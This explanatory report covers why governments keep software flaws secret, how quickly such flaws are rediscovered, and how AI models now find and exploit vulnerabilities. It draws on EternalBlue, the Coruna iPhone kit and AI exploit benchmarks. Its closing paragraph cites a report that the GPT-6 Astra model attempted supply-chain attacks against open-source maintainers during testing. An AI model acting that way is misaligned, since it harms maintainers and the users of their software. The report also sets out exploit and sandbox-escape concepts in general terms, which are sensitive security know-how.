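# AI Vulnerability Discovery and the Secrecy of Government Exploits

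## Why governments keep software flaws secret

Intelligence services, armed forces and police forces break into computers and phones to copy messages, follow people and sometimes damage equipment. To break into well-defended targets, they rely on software flaws that the maker has not yet discovered. They keep these flaws secret because a maker that learns of one will repair it. AI models can now search for the same flaws. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics*, recount the AI company Anthropic's report that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of candidate flaws across major operating systems and browsers. An agency that already holds one of those flaws could lose the use of it if the maker repairs it. How much that matters depends on how useful the flaw was to the agency and how often agencies were already losing such flaws for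 other reasons.

### One flaw, from mistake to patch

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that lets someone do something its designers meant to prevent. Imagine a messaging app that shows a preview of every picture it receives. Each picture file lists its size, and the app sets aside that much memory before copying the picture in. The programmer forgot to make the app check that the listed size is correct. Ordinary pictures fit, so nobody notices for years. Then a researcher reading the code realises that a picture bigger than its listed size would spill into the neighbouring memory, which holds data that controls what the app does.

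At this point the researcher has found a flaw but can't yet use it. Most such spills only crash the app. The researcher has to do further work to shape the surplus data so that the phone runs commands the researcher chooses, and still more to make this happen reliably, on different models, without the owner noticing. The finished picture is an exploit, which is a working method or program that uses one or more vulnerabilities to break in.

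Even this exploit does not give access to the whole phone. Modern phones confine each app to a sandbox, a compartment from which it cannot read other apps' data. To escape the sandbox, the researcher needs a second flaw, in the operating system, and perhaps a third to gain full control. A set of exploits used together in this way is called an exploit chain. For *Crash (exploit) and burn*, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) consulted about thirty people from the trade and from government. She concludes that attackers now often need a chain to achieve anything against a modern, enterprise-grade system.

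The flaw is a zero-day as long as the app's maker does not know about the missing check or has had no time to fix it. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to act, and people use it for both the flaw and the exploit. If somebody tells the maker, its programmers add the check and release a corrected version, called a patch. The malicious picture then does nothing on phones that install the patch, but it still works on the rest. The flaw is now an n-day, which means it is publicly known and usually has a patch, but remains open on machines that nobody has updated.

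*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) explains that attackers need zero-days against organisations that keep up with patches, while n-days are enough against the rest. A criminal who will take any victim can therefore rely on n-days, but a spy service that has to get into one particular ministry often needs a zero-day.

### Who uses exploits, and where they come from

Governments probably use exploits most for foreign intelligence, copying documents and messages from computers that belong to other states, their officials and their companies. Armed forces also use exploits, and DeSombre Bernsen describes cyber operations that support conventional military ones and some that have physical effects, such as disabling machinery that a computer controls. Police use exploits for a narrower purpose. When messages travel encrypted from one phone to another, intercepting them under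 a warrant yields only scrambled text, so investigators with a warrant may instead hack the suspect's phone and read the messages there. There is little public evidence on police hacking. DeSombre Bernsen counts law-enforcement agencies among the users of these tools, but she concentrates on intelligence and military buyers.

Agencies either develop exploits themselves or buy them. DeSombre Bernsen found that the United States buys more and more tools from outside, even though it makes highly sophisticated ones itself. Its suppliers range from large defence contractors such as RTX and L3Harris to small specialist firms and individual researchers, with brokers in between. Some sell individual exploits, while others sell a year's access to everything they find. Governments without much expertise can buy complete packages, the best known of which is Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli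 company NSO Group.

Commercial suppliers account for many of the exploits that defenders detect. Google attributed about half of the zero-days it found in use in 2023 and 2024 to vendors with government customers, and in 2025 spyware companies led its list of zero-day users, ahead of states such as China, according to the Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching*. Google counted 90 zero-days in use that year. These figures cover only detected exploits, so they presumably under-represent the most careful intelligence services.

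Exploits are expensive because they take skilled people a long time to develop. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees estimated that a zero-day exploit for a widely used product takes six to eighteen months of full-time work. Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and found a median development time of 22 days, but that figure excludes the time spent finding a usable flaw, and products in 2016 were easier to attack than today's.

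The best public evidence on prices is what brokers advertise, though these are offers rather than recorded sales. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days and up to $5 million for Android. It offered $3 million to $5 million for WhatsApp or iMessage, up to $3.5 million for Apple's Safari browser and up to $3 million for Google's Chrome. Pesoli and colleagues stress that buyers pay such sums for working access that others do not have, not for the bug itself. The person who found the flaw may receive little of the money. A former official of the White House cyber office told DeSombre Bernsen that an ill-informed researcher might sell a good bug for $100,000 that could cost $750,000 to $1 million by the time it reached a customer.

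### What secrecy is worth and how it ends

Disclosure can make an exploit useless, whereas a missile still works after the enemy has read its manual. A single update from the vendor can close the flaw on every machine that installs it, which may include all of an agency's targets.

A captured iPhone hacking kit shows how quickly software updates make exploits obsolete. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) lists 23 exploits in the kit, arranged in five full chains. The first of its five browser exploits targets versions 13 to 15.1.1 of Apple's operating system, and Apple fixed that flaw in version 15.2. The second works from 15.2 until Apple's fix in 15.6, and the other three cover later versions up to 17.2.1. The kit's makers therefore needed five browser exploits to cover a little over four years of iPhone software. Suppliers plan for these fixes, and the Atlantic Council notes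 that NSO Group reportedly kept several zero-day exploits at the same time and moved from one to the next as patches arrived.

Keeping a flaw secret usually leaves the agency's own country vulnerable too, because the same software runs there and the flaw remains unpatched. The risk is acceptable only if nobody else is likely to find or use the flaw, a judgement that American officials call NOBUS, for "nobody but us".

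Someone else may well find a flaw that a government is keeping secret. Researchers call this a bug collision, or rediscovery. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees say that collisions are becoming more common because a handful of large companies make most of the products that researchers study. Collisions also make it harder for buyers to trust sellers. If another party turns out to have the same exploit, the buyer has only the seller's word that someone else found the bug independently and that the seller did not sell it twice.

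Using an exploit also risks exposing it, because it has to be sent to the target's machine, where a defender may record it. Google's analysts got their first pieces of the Coruna exploit kit this way in February 2025, when they caught a surveillance company's customer using it. The browser flaw that those pieces exploited was already an n-day, which Apple had patched in January 2024. In summer 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found the same kit on hacked Ukrainian websites, where a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against selected visitors. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency. They once deployed a test version that left the developers' internal code names readable, which is how Google learned the kit's name.

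It is unclear how Coruna passed from one user to the next. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *US military contractor likely built iPhone hacking tools used by Russian spies*, traces it to L3Harris. Two former employees told him that the company's hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of it. Bruce Schneier, in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, cites both this claim and one researcher's opinion that the code very likely comes from US government tools. The circumstantial evidence is good, but it rests on anonymous witnesses and similarities in the code.

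Theft is better documented because one thief, Peter Williams, confessed. He stole eight exploit components from his employer over three years and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The employer had meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies. Lawfare reports that Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, and the journalist Kim Zetter identifies the broker as Operation Zero in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. Williams admitted that his employer had lost $35 million, and in February 2026 the judge ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million. Prosecutors have not said which exploits he sold, so any connection to Coruna is a guess.

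A secret flaw can also disappear without anyone discovering it. In the invented messaging app, the programmers might replace the whole picture viewer with a faster one, removing the flaw along with the old code. Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed* explains that Lillian Ablon calls flaws that survive only in older versions of a product "zombies", and flaws in a product whose vendor has stopped issuing updates "immortal". Routine rewriting may have stopped some of the exploits in Coruna. Google could name the iPhone update that stopped each of six exploits, but could not name a matching entry in the public register of vulnerabilities. Apple may have repaired those flaws quietly or changed the code for unrelated reasons, and Google's provisional list does not show which.

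### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The standard example of a lost government secret is a flaw in Microsoft Windows. According to Schneier's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, the US government discovered the flaw before 2014, most likely through the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign communications. The NSA's exploit for it was code-named EternalBlue.

Former employees who spoke anonymously to the Washington Post in May 2017 are the only source for what the NSA gained from EternalBlue, which it used for more than five years. The Daily Herald ran the story as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. One former employee called the intelligence haul "unreal", and another compared the work to "fishing with dynamite". Early versions tended to crash the target's computer, which earned the tool the nickname EternalBlueScreen, and at that stage operators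 needed a senior supervisor's approval for every target. Some officials worried enough about the flaw to discuss telling Microsoft. One of the former employees said that if a target noticed the exploit and used it against the United States, the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable.

In August 2016 an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a first set of NSA hacking tools online. Officials in the Obama administration judged that the exposed exploits had lost much of their intelligence value and decided that the NSA should alert the affected vendors. In May 2017 it was still unclear how the group had obtained the tools. Former officials said the tools were identical to ones taken by Harold Martin, a former NSA contractor whom the FBI had arrested for hoarding classified files.

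The agency eventually warned Microsoft about EternalBlue, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. Goodin recounts in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* that the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue about a month later. This gave criminals a working exploit, which would have taken them weeks or months of skilled work to build from a description of the flaw alone.

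On 12 May 2017 attackers released WannaCry, a program that encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom in Bitcoin. They had combined EternalBlue with code that spread the program from machine to machine automatically. It reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). These included machines at Russia's Interior Ministry and at Brazilian tax offices. The US government blamed North Korea, and in 2018 it charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, with taking part in the conspiracy behind the attack. The Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* puts the damage from the conspiracy's malicious software at hundreds of millions of dollars, if not billions.

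The losses WannaCry caused at England's National Health Service are among the best recorded, though the service was not a specific target. The attack disrupted at least 80 of 236 hospital and other trusts. It locked 34 of them out of devices, and the other 46 reported disruption without infection, in some cases because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. Health officials counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the full number at more than 19,000. The disruption would have been worse if a security researcher had not found and activated a "kill switch" in the program on the first evening.

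The Department of Health's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) estimates that the attack cost the service £92 million. This much-quoted figure is uncertain. The department assumed that the attack disrupted 1% of care for a week, which gave £19 million. It attributed nearly all the rest to computer repairs in the following weeks, but admits it had too little data to estimate the cost of those repairs robustly.

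In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), Microsoft compares the loss of the exploit to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military, and demands that governments report flaws to vendors instead of stockpiling them. But the White House homeland security adviser, Thomas Bossert, said the NSA was "not at all" at fault, according to CyberScoop's *White House defends NSA, thanks Microsoft, Facebook for countering North Korean hackers*. Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, said that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament".

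The dates support both sides. By 12 May the patch was 59 days old, so WannaCry spread through an n-day. Every infected NHS organisation was running Windows systems that were either unpatched or too old for Microsoft to support, and most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available. The health service's digital agency had sent out alerts in March and April, and the National Audit Office adds that properly managed firewalls would have protected even unpatched organisations. Hospitals therefore carry some of the responsibility, but the NSA left them only two months to patch. If it had told Microsoft when its own officials first raised the idea, hospitals would have had years, and the Shadow Brokers would have published an exploit for a flaw that most of the world had long since fixed.

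The gains and losses also fell on different people. The NSA collected intelligence for five years, though outsiders cannot check how much. US systems mostly escaped WannaCry, partly because the military and other institutions had upgraded vulnerable software by then. Much of the harm fell on patients and taxpayers in other countries, who had no say in the decision to keep the flaw secret. The threat continued after WannaCry, and by 2019 state hackers in North Korea, Russia and China had all adopted EternalBlue, according to Task & Purpose.

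## How long a flaw stays secret

The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years and then lost it through a leak. As far as is publicly known, nobody outside the agency found the same flaw in that time. Whether that was luck or normal matters to any agency that stockpiles exploits. The files leaked by the Shadow Brokers provide only weak evidence. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) note that one of five serious flaws in the leak had already appeared in other people's attacks and been patched. They advise treating this one-in-five rate sceptically, because outsiders don't know what share of the NSA's stock the leak contained.

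### Rediscovery and "nobody but us"

A flaw counts as rediscovered only if the second finder worked independently, so an exploit that a broker sells twice or a thief copies does not qualify. Herr and colleagues also distinguish rediscovery from a bug collision, a term they use only for the moment a privately held flaw becomes public.

The standard example is Heartbleed, a flaw in the free encryption library OpenSSL, which handled as much as two thirds of web traffic in 2014. The flaw had been in the code for years when Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently within a few days of each other.

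It is often hard to establish whether discoveries are independent. Herr and colleagues mention two well-known researchers, Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich, whose reports drew attention to Microsoft's malware scanner. Anyone following their work for a few months could have guessed that the scanner contained more flaws, so later discoveries in it were not strictly independent.

NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", is NSA jargon for a flaw that only the agency can exploit. The idea's best-known public defender is Michael Hayden, who directed the NSA from 1999 to 2005. In a 2013 interview with the Washington Post, he described a weakness in encryption that would take "four acres of Cray computers" to exploit. He argued that if nobody else has such machines, the NSA has no legal or ethical duty to get the weakness fixed and may use it.

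In Hayden's example, a rival could know all about the weakness and still lack the computers to exploit it. With most software flaws, anyone competent who finds one can eventually exploit it, so treating such a flaw as NOBUS means betting that no one else will find it. DeSombre Bernsen concludes that governments can almost never be sure a capability is theirs alone. The United States and China both buy from an opaque international market, and neither knows whether suppliers are selling overlapping tools to the other.

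### Two counts from 2017

The best data on rediscovery predate the use of AI to search for flaws. Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied 207 exploits from the private records of a group of developers they call BUSBY. More than half of the exploits attacked closed-source commercial software, and Microsoft was the most frequent target.

Three analysts read the exploit code and notes to determine when BUSBY had found each flaw. They then spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw searching patch announcements, public registers and old mailing lists for signs that someone else had published it. Running the exploit against current software would have been a surer test, but in most cases BUSBY did not allow it.

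By March 2016, outsiders had published 75 of the 207 flaws. BUSBY itself had published another eight, which Ablon and Bogart include in their 40% figure for the whole period. For 21 more, programmers had rewritten the surrounding code, and 13 were in products that no longer received updates. The analysts could not determine the status of 24. The remaining 66 were still secret in current software.

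To estimate a yearly rate, Ablon and Bogart imagined an agency that checks its stockpile once a year and throws out any flaws that have become public. They calculated the share lost in each year and took the median, 5.76%. This is the source of the often-quoted statement that others find about 5.7% of a stockpile within a year.

The median yearly loss of 5.7% describes a typical year but is a poor guide to a bad one, because the losses came in bunches. The standard deviation of the yearly shares was 6.79 percentage points, larger than the median. Checking more often lowered the median, even though the same exploits were lost. With checks every 90 days it was 0.87%, which adds up to only about 3.5% over four quarters, and with monthly checks it was zero.

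Herr and colleagues used public records instead. They took bug reports for four widely used products and kept the flaws that developers had rated high or critical, as well as medium ones for OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Found more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
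| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These rates are probably too low. A second finder has a reason to report a flaw only until the developer publishes a fix, often within a few weeks, so later discoveries aren't counted. Discoveries that people keep secret aren't counted either. Records are also incomplete. OpenSSL's own list credits only Mehta with finding Heartbleed, so the best-known rediscovery is not among the two in the table. However, bounty hunters occasionally report the same flaw under several names, which inflates the rates.

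The table comes from the paper's October 2017 revision. In the July original, Herr and colleagues relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's bug database. Many of those labels linked two reports from ClusterFuzz, Google's automatic testing system, or two reports from the same person. After checking by hand, they lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

Herr and colleagues also dropped their suggestion that rediscovered government flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They had based that figure on their rediscovery rates and an outside estimate of the NSA's holdings, but they concede in the revision that too little is publicly known about what agencies hold to support such a calculation. The one-third figure still appears in the summary on Harvard's website, but it deserves no weight.

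### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the difference comes from the flaws themselves. BUSBY's experts kept flaws that could support an exploit, while a public bug tracker includes every flaw that meets a severity threshold. Easier and less serious flaws seem more likely to be found by more than one person. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for people who report flaws, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of the most severe flaws in its programmes had more than one finder, compared with 28.1% in the next grade down.

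The searchers differ too. Two people reporting Chrome flaws are often seeking the same reward with the same tools. Ablon and Bogart compared one private team with the public at large, and they suspect that private teams look for different things by different methods. People who read code by hand tend to find different flaws than fuzzers, which are programs that feed random or malformed input to software until something crashes.

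An agency needs to know how often hostile agencies secretly find the same flaws, and neither comparison quite measures that. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, named after the American procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, notes that critics of secrecy worry most about such discoveries. Ablon and Bogart think the rate could be higher than theirs, because rival exploit developers want similar flaws and use similar techniques. It could also be lower, because a team that already has a few exploits for a target has little reason to look for more. One team told them that someone else found one of its flaws less than once a year.

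Timing explains much of the remaining disagreement between the estimates. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the duplicates arrived within a month of the first report. A stockpile contains many older flaws that are already past this early period of higher risk. BUSBY's own exploits show the same pattern. Of the 127 with usable dates and a clear outcome, 26 became public in their first year. Even as a share of all 207 exploits, that is 12.6%, almost the same as the 12.7% in *Taking Stock*. The match is this close partly by luck, given how differently the two teams counted, but the disagreement is smaller than the headline figures of 6% and 13% suggest.

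Herr and colleagues put their records and scripts online, but RAND's data remain private, so outsiders can't check them. However, BUSBY's exploits are much closer to what an agency would hold, which makes RAND's data the better guide for an agency, provided one uses more of them than the 5.7% figure.

### A model of the loss

We can forecast from these rates by assuming that every secret flaw runs the same risk of discovery, whatever its age. If r is the loss rate per year, the share still secret after t years is exp(−rt). This share falls fast at first and then more slowly, because each year removes the same fraction of a smaller stock.

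A loss of 5.7% in one year means that exp(−r) is 0.943, so r is 0.0587. An agency that starts with 100 exploits has 94 left after a year. If r were ten times as high, it would have 56 left. The yearly loss would rise from 6 exploits to 44, which is less than tenfold because each exploit can be lost only once.

Ablon and Bogart also give an average life of 6.9 years, and here the formula exposes a puzzle. Under a constant loss rate the average life is 1/r, so an r of 0.0587 implies 17 years. An average of 6.9 years needs an r of 0.145, about two and a half times as high. The choice between the two rates makes a large difference to the forecast:

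| Loss rate r | Left of 100 after 1 year | Left after 5 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0587 (from the 5.7% loss) | 94 | 75 | 12 years |
| 0.145 (from the 6.9-year life) | 87 | 48 | 4.8 years |
| 0.587 (ten times the 5.7% rate) | 56 | 5 | 14 months |
| 1.45 (ten times the 6.9-year rate) | 23 | fewer than 1 | 6 months |

It is tempting to blame ordinary rewriting of software for the shorter life. The exploit developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed said that most of their exploits died that way. But the 6.9-year figure leaves out the 21 exploits that rewriting removed. It covers only the 127 that were either still secret or published by outsiders. (Among BUSBY's exploits, outside publication was also more than three times as common as rewriting, whatever the developers remembered.)

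The gap comes from how Ablon and Bogart calculated the two numbers. For the 5.7%, they divided each year's losses by a stock that included rewritten flaws, flaws in abandoned products and flaws of uncertain status. These made up around 40% of the stock in a typical year, and by definition none of them could count as found. Without them, the 5.7% would be nearer 10%. Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from using a median, which gives a year of heavy losses no more weight than one just above the median, while the average life reflects every recorded death.

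0.145 is therefore the better starting point for a flaw in software that is still maintained, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.113 to 0.186. The average life is partly extrapolated, because about half of the 127 exploits were still secret when the study ended. Half could be expected to become known within about five years, and a quarter within eighteen months.

Real losses depart from the convenient assumption of a constant r in several ways. BUSBY lost new exploits faster than old ones. It lost 26 of 127 in the first year after discovery, but only 10 of the 96 it could still follow in the second. This pattern would make sense if some flaws are easier to find than others, because the easy ones would be found early and the harder ones would remain.

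The formula also treats each loss as independent, but a published flaw draws other researchers to the same part of the code. After investigators found that the Stuxnet worm had used flaws in the handling of fonts, so many people searched for similar ones that they nearly eliminated the whole class. An agency with five exploits of one kind can lose them all in a month. Even so, exploits sometimes stay secret after a nearby flaw is published. Of the 24 BUSBY exploits that Ablon and Bogart identified as very close to a published flaw, 9 were still secret.

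A chain of flaws is likely to fail sooner than a single flaw, because losing any one flaw breaks the chain. If each flaw has a yearly loss rate of r, a chain of three independent flaws has a rate of 3r. At 0.0587 per flaw, 84 of 100 such chains would survive a year, and at ten times that rate only 17 would. Only 6 of the 127 BUSBY exploits combined different kinds of flaw, so loss rates from 2002 to 2016 are probably too low for the long chains that attackers need today.

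RAND's measurement of r counts only flaws that were made public. If a foreign service finds the flaw and keeps it secret, the agency's exploit still works and the agency still counts it as good. But NOBUS no longer holds, and the agency's own country is exposed without knowing it. The formula also leaves out theft and detection during use. It doesn't include the new exploits an agency adds either, so it can't show whether the stock is shrinking.

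### Do AI searchers find the same flaws?

The first argument for a higher r is that AI increases the amount of searching. Experts who spoke to Ablon and Bogart estimated that the world has between 300 and 3,000 top-level vulnerability researchers. Software that reads code competently adds to their searching at little cost. However, more searching raises r only if it finds some of the particular flaws an agency holds, and how likely that is depends on how many flaws there are in total.

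Security researchers have long argued over whether flaws are dense or sparse. If a product contains only a few, independent searchers will keep finding the same ones, and every fix removes a noticeable part of the supply. If it contains thousands, searchers will rarely find the same one, and fixing a hundred barely reduces the supply. Ablon and Bogart recount that in 2014 Bruce Schneier thought flaws were plentiful, while Dan Geer, another security specialist, thought they were sparse enough for the US government to corner the market. The low collision rate that Ablon and Bogart found is consistent with either a dense pool or a small pool of flaws that are very hard to find.

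The overlap between searchers can help to estimate the total pool of flaws, using a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams search a browser independently and each finds 100 flaws. If 50 are the same, the second team has found half of the first team's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws, and the pool holds around 200. If only 2 are the same, the estimate is 5,000. The pool is about a × b / m, where a and b are the two teams' totals and m is the number in common. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice both teams find the easy ones, so the true pool is larger than the estimate.

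The published AI results give the total number of bugs found, but not how many of them agencies already held. Pesoli and colleagues cite Mozilla's report that Anthropic's Mythos model identified 271 bugs for version 150 of the Firefox browser. If Firefox contained 500 flaws, all equally likely to be found, an agency would lose about 54% of its Firefox holdings when those 271 were fixed. If it contained 5,000, the agency would lose about 5%, which would be normal for a year.

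Some evidence suggests that the number of undiscovered flaws is large. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity. *Taking Stock* reports 472 high or critical flaws in Firefox's long-support releases from 2012 to 2016, so one model added more than a third of that number in a single release. The comparison is rough because the two counts use different versions of the browser. Firefox was already among the most heavily tested programs in the world. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reported 22 flaws in it over two weeks, and evidently many more remained.

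OpenBSD is an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. In his Cambridge dissertation, Andy Ozment found evidence that people were discovering flaws in it at a falling rate, as expected if the pool of flaws was sparse and they were using it up. Yet Mythos later found long-lived bugs there too, according to Pesoli and colleagues. Flaws may have become scarce for the people and tools of the time but remained plentiful for a searcher with different abilities.

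Other evidence suggests that similar searchers keep finding the same flaws. Even in the revised version of *Taking Stock*, many of the Chrome duplicates were flaws that both ClusterFuzz and an outside researcher had found. Herr and colleagues counted these as real rediscoveries, reasoning that attackers can also run widely available tools. One of BUSBY's analysts wrote three exploits, believing they used three different flaws, and learned that they all used the same one only when somebody else published it.

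AI searches also find the same flaw more than once. Mozilla's system for running models on Firefox has a stage that merges duplicates, and Pesoli and colleagues count removing duplicates as part of the basic effort the work requires. The totals that companies announce exclude these duplicates. A better test would require publishing the raw finds from repeated runs of one model, and from several models on the same version of the same program.

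High overlap in the flaws that AI models find would threaten some exploits more than others. If all the popular models find the same thousand flaws, a second company's search adds little to the first, and a flaw outside that thousand is fairly likely to stay secret. An agency's exploits would be most at risk if it had found them with a similar model, while flaws that human experts found by unusual methods would last longer.

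Flaws that people find by reading code are probably becoming easier for others to rediscover. Before language models, automated searching mostly meant fuzzing, which often missed those flaws. Language models can read unfamiliar code and suggest what might be wrong with it, which is much closer to what BUSBY's analysts did. It would be surprising if this left r unchanged for heavily studied software.

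Nobody has shown that the increase is tenfold, and the rate may not be steady. A new model could find most of the flaws within its reach in a few months, and discoveries would then slow until a stronger model arrived. An agency would see sudden losses separated by quieter periods. A yearly average would describe that pattern badly, just as the median described BUSBY's badly.

### Where "nobody but us" still holds

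A NOBUS judgement is hardest to defend for popular open-source code. Anyone can download OpenSSL and have a model search it for flaws, and two parties independently found Heartbleed, an old mistake in that code, in the same week without a model. In RAND's data, exploits for open-source software lasted 6.5 years on average and those for closed software 6.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Openness probably mattered little because skilled readers were scarce, so few people studied the code even when it was public. As models make such study easier, an official who wants to keep an OpenSSL flaw secret has to argue that it is too subtle for current models to find, and has to make that argument again for each new model.

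Flaws in rare, closed hardware are easier to keep secret. To find one in the control unit of a foreign army's radio network, an outside researcher would have to obtain the unit, extract its software and build a test bench, with no reward programme to pay for the work. One team told Ablon and Bogart that preparation can easily take a month even for ordinary products. AI can speed up reading the software, but someone still has to obtain the device first.

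A separate RAND analysis of public vulnerability records offers some indirect support for this. Flaws had an average life span of 1,115 days in enterprise IT infrastructure and 1,078 days in other IT infrastructure, longer than in other kinds of software. These products are far more common than a military radio, so the figures are only weak evidence.

But rare hardware often contains common software. Ablon and Bogart describe a flaw in Microsoft code that had been copied into another company's product. Microsoft patched its own version, but the copy remained vulnerable. Anyone who knows about the shared code can use such a patch to work out where to look. The army that owns the radios also has plenty of them to study and a strong reason to do so. Here NOBUS is more convincing against criminals and hobbyists than against the state that the agency is spying on.

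The strongest claims concern weaknesses that can't be exploited through knowledge of the flaw alone. For example, an encryption device might have a deliberate fault that lets the holder of one secret number read its traffic. A researcher who found the fault still couldn't read the traffic without the number, and neither could a thousand AI systems searching for flaws, if the mathematics protecting the number is sound. If the researcher published the fault, the agency would still lose its access once owners replaced the device. The worse danger is that the number could leak. The thefts from Trenchant and the NSA involved whole exploits, and a secret number is much easier to carry away.

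Hayden's four acres of computers keep others out because they are expensive, and that protection weakens as computing becomes cheaper and other governments and companies build large data centres. It can also disappear suddenly if a mathematician finds a method that needs less computation. Public rediscovery rates don't help in judging this risk, because bug trackers contain few cryptographic flaws of this kind. Herr and colleagues repeat the common view that the NSA's strength in mathematics gives it an unusually large share of cryptographic flaws.

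## What AI models can find, exploit and reconstruct

Someone could discover the flaw in the invented messaging app by reading its code and noticing that nothing checks the size of a picture. Someone who had only heard about the missing check could build a malicious picture that exploits it. A person with no inside knowledge could compare the app before and after a security update, see that the programmers had added a check, and work out what had been wrong. AI models can now do all three. Finding a flaw, exploiting it and reconstructing it from clues each threaten an agency's secrets in a different way.

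An agency loses its exploit if a vendor's model finds the underlying flaw, and loses exclusive use of it if a rival service's model does. Models that can exploit flaws increase the number of people who can use one once they know about it. This makes every leak and every patch more dangerous, although the ability to exploit flaws doesn't expose secrets on its own. Models that can reconstruct exploits shorten the time between the first clue and someone else having a working copy.

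A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws in Firefox. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether it could also exploit them, but the exploit they describe worked only in a test setting.

### Finding unknown flaws

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Mythos Preview searches for vulnerabilities. The user gives the model a program and brief instructions. The model reads the code, identifies possible mistakes and tests each one. It then returns a report, with a working exploit if it has built one. The organisations that Anthropic allowed to use the model could repeat this across large bodies of code.

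The testing step matters because a model that only reads code raises many false alarms. In 2025 only about 5% of the reports that reached curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were valid. By October 2026 the maintainer who had complained about bad reports was describing a high volume of good ones. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review that began with more than 50,000 sources, traces this improvement across the field. In June 2025, companies judged 72% of 886 reports from the firm XBOW's AI agent to be genuine. In 2026 independent firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings by Mythos Preview, which had searched code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years. In October 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, reached 94.5% on one company's code.

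These percentages measure what share of a model's reports are correct, but an agency with a secret flaw needs to know what share of existing flaws the model finds. Lbath and colleagues chose to measure correct reports because reviewers can check every report, whereas nobody knows what a model has missed. A model that is right nine times out of ten might find half the flaws in a browser or one in a hundred. So even excellent scores aren't enough to calculate the new value of r, the yearly loss rate.

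Public records give some indirect evidence that models may be reaching flaws that had outlasted many rounds of human search. Lbath and colleagues studied software in which they could date each bug, and found that reports of severe bugs at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent in July to October 2026 as in 2025. This ought to worry an agency with an ageing stockpile, because RAND's data had suggested that older exploits were safer than new ones.

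AI's share of the rise is uncertain. An AI system is listed as the finder in under 3% of records, but most records list no tool. Total disclosures also more than doubled, and the age of the bug is known for only 2% to 3% of records outside the Linux kernel. The number of people searching has clearly grown. In the first ten months of 2026, 10,326 finders were credited, compared with 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people who had never received one before. Many of these newcomers presumably found easy flaws, but the search is no longer limited to top researchers.

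### Turning a flaw into an exploit

ExploitBench measures how well a model can build an exploit for a known flaw. According to the security company MindFort, it uses 20 serious flaws from 13 releases of Google's Chrome browser, all in V8, the part that runs the programs in web pages. The model has to make real copies of the browser run commands of its choosing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models independently of their developers, uses the benchmark to report the share of attack goals a model achieves. Mosk gives ExploitBench scores from spring 2026 of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8.

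Those scores are already out of date. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100%, up from 78.5% for the model before it, according to Alex Goryachev, who writes about AI. OpenAI and CAISI may have set the test up differently, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but the upward trend is clear enough. Besides exploiting known flaws, Astra discovered exploitable zero-days on its own in browsers and operating systems, Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

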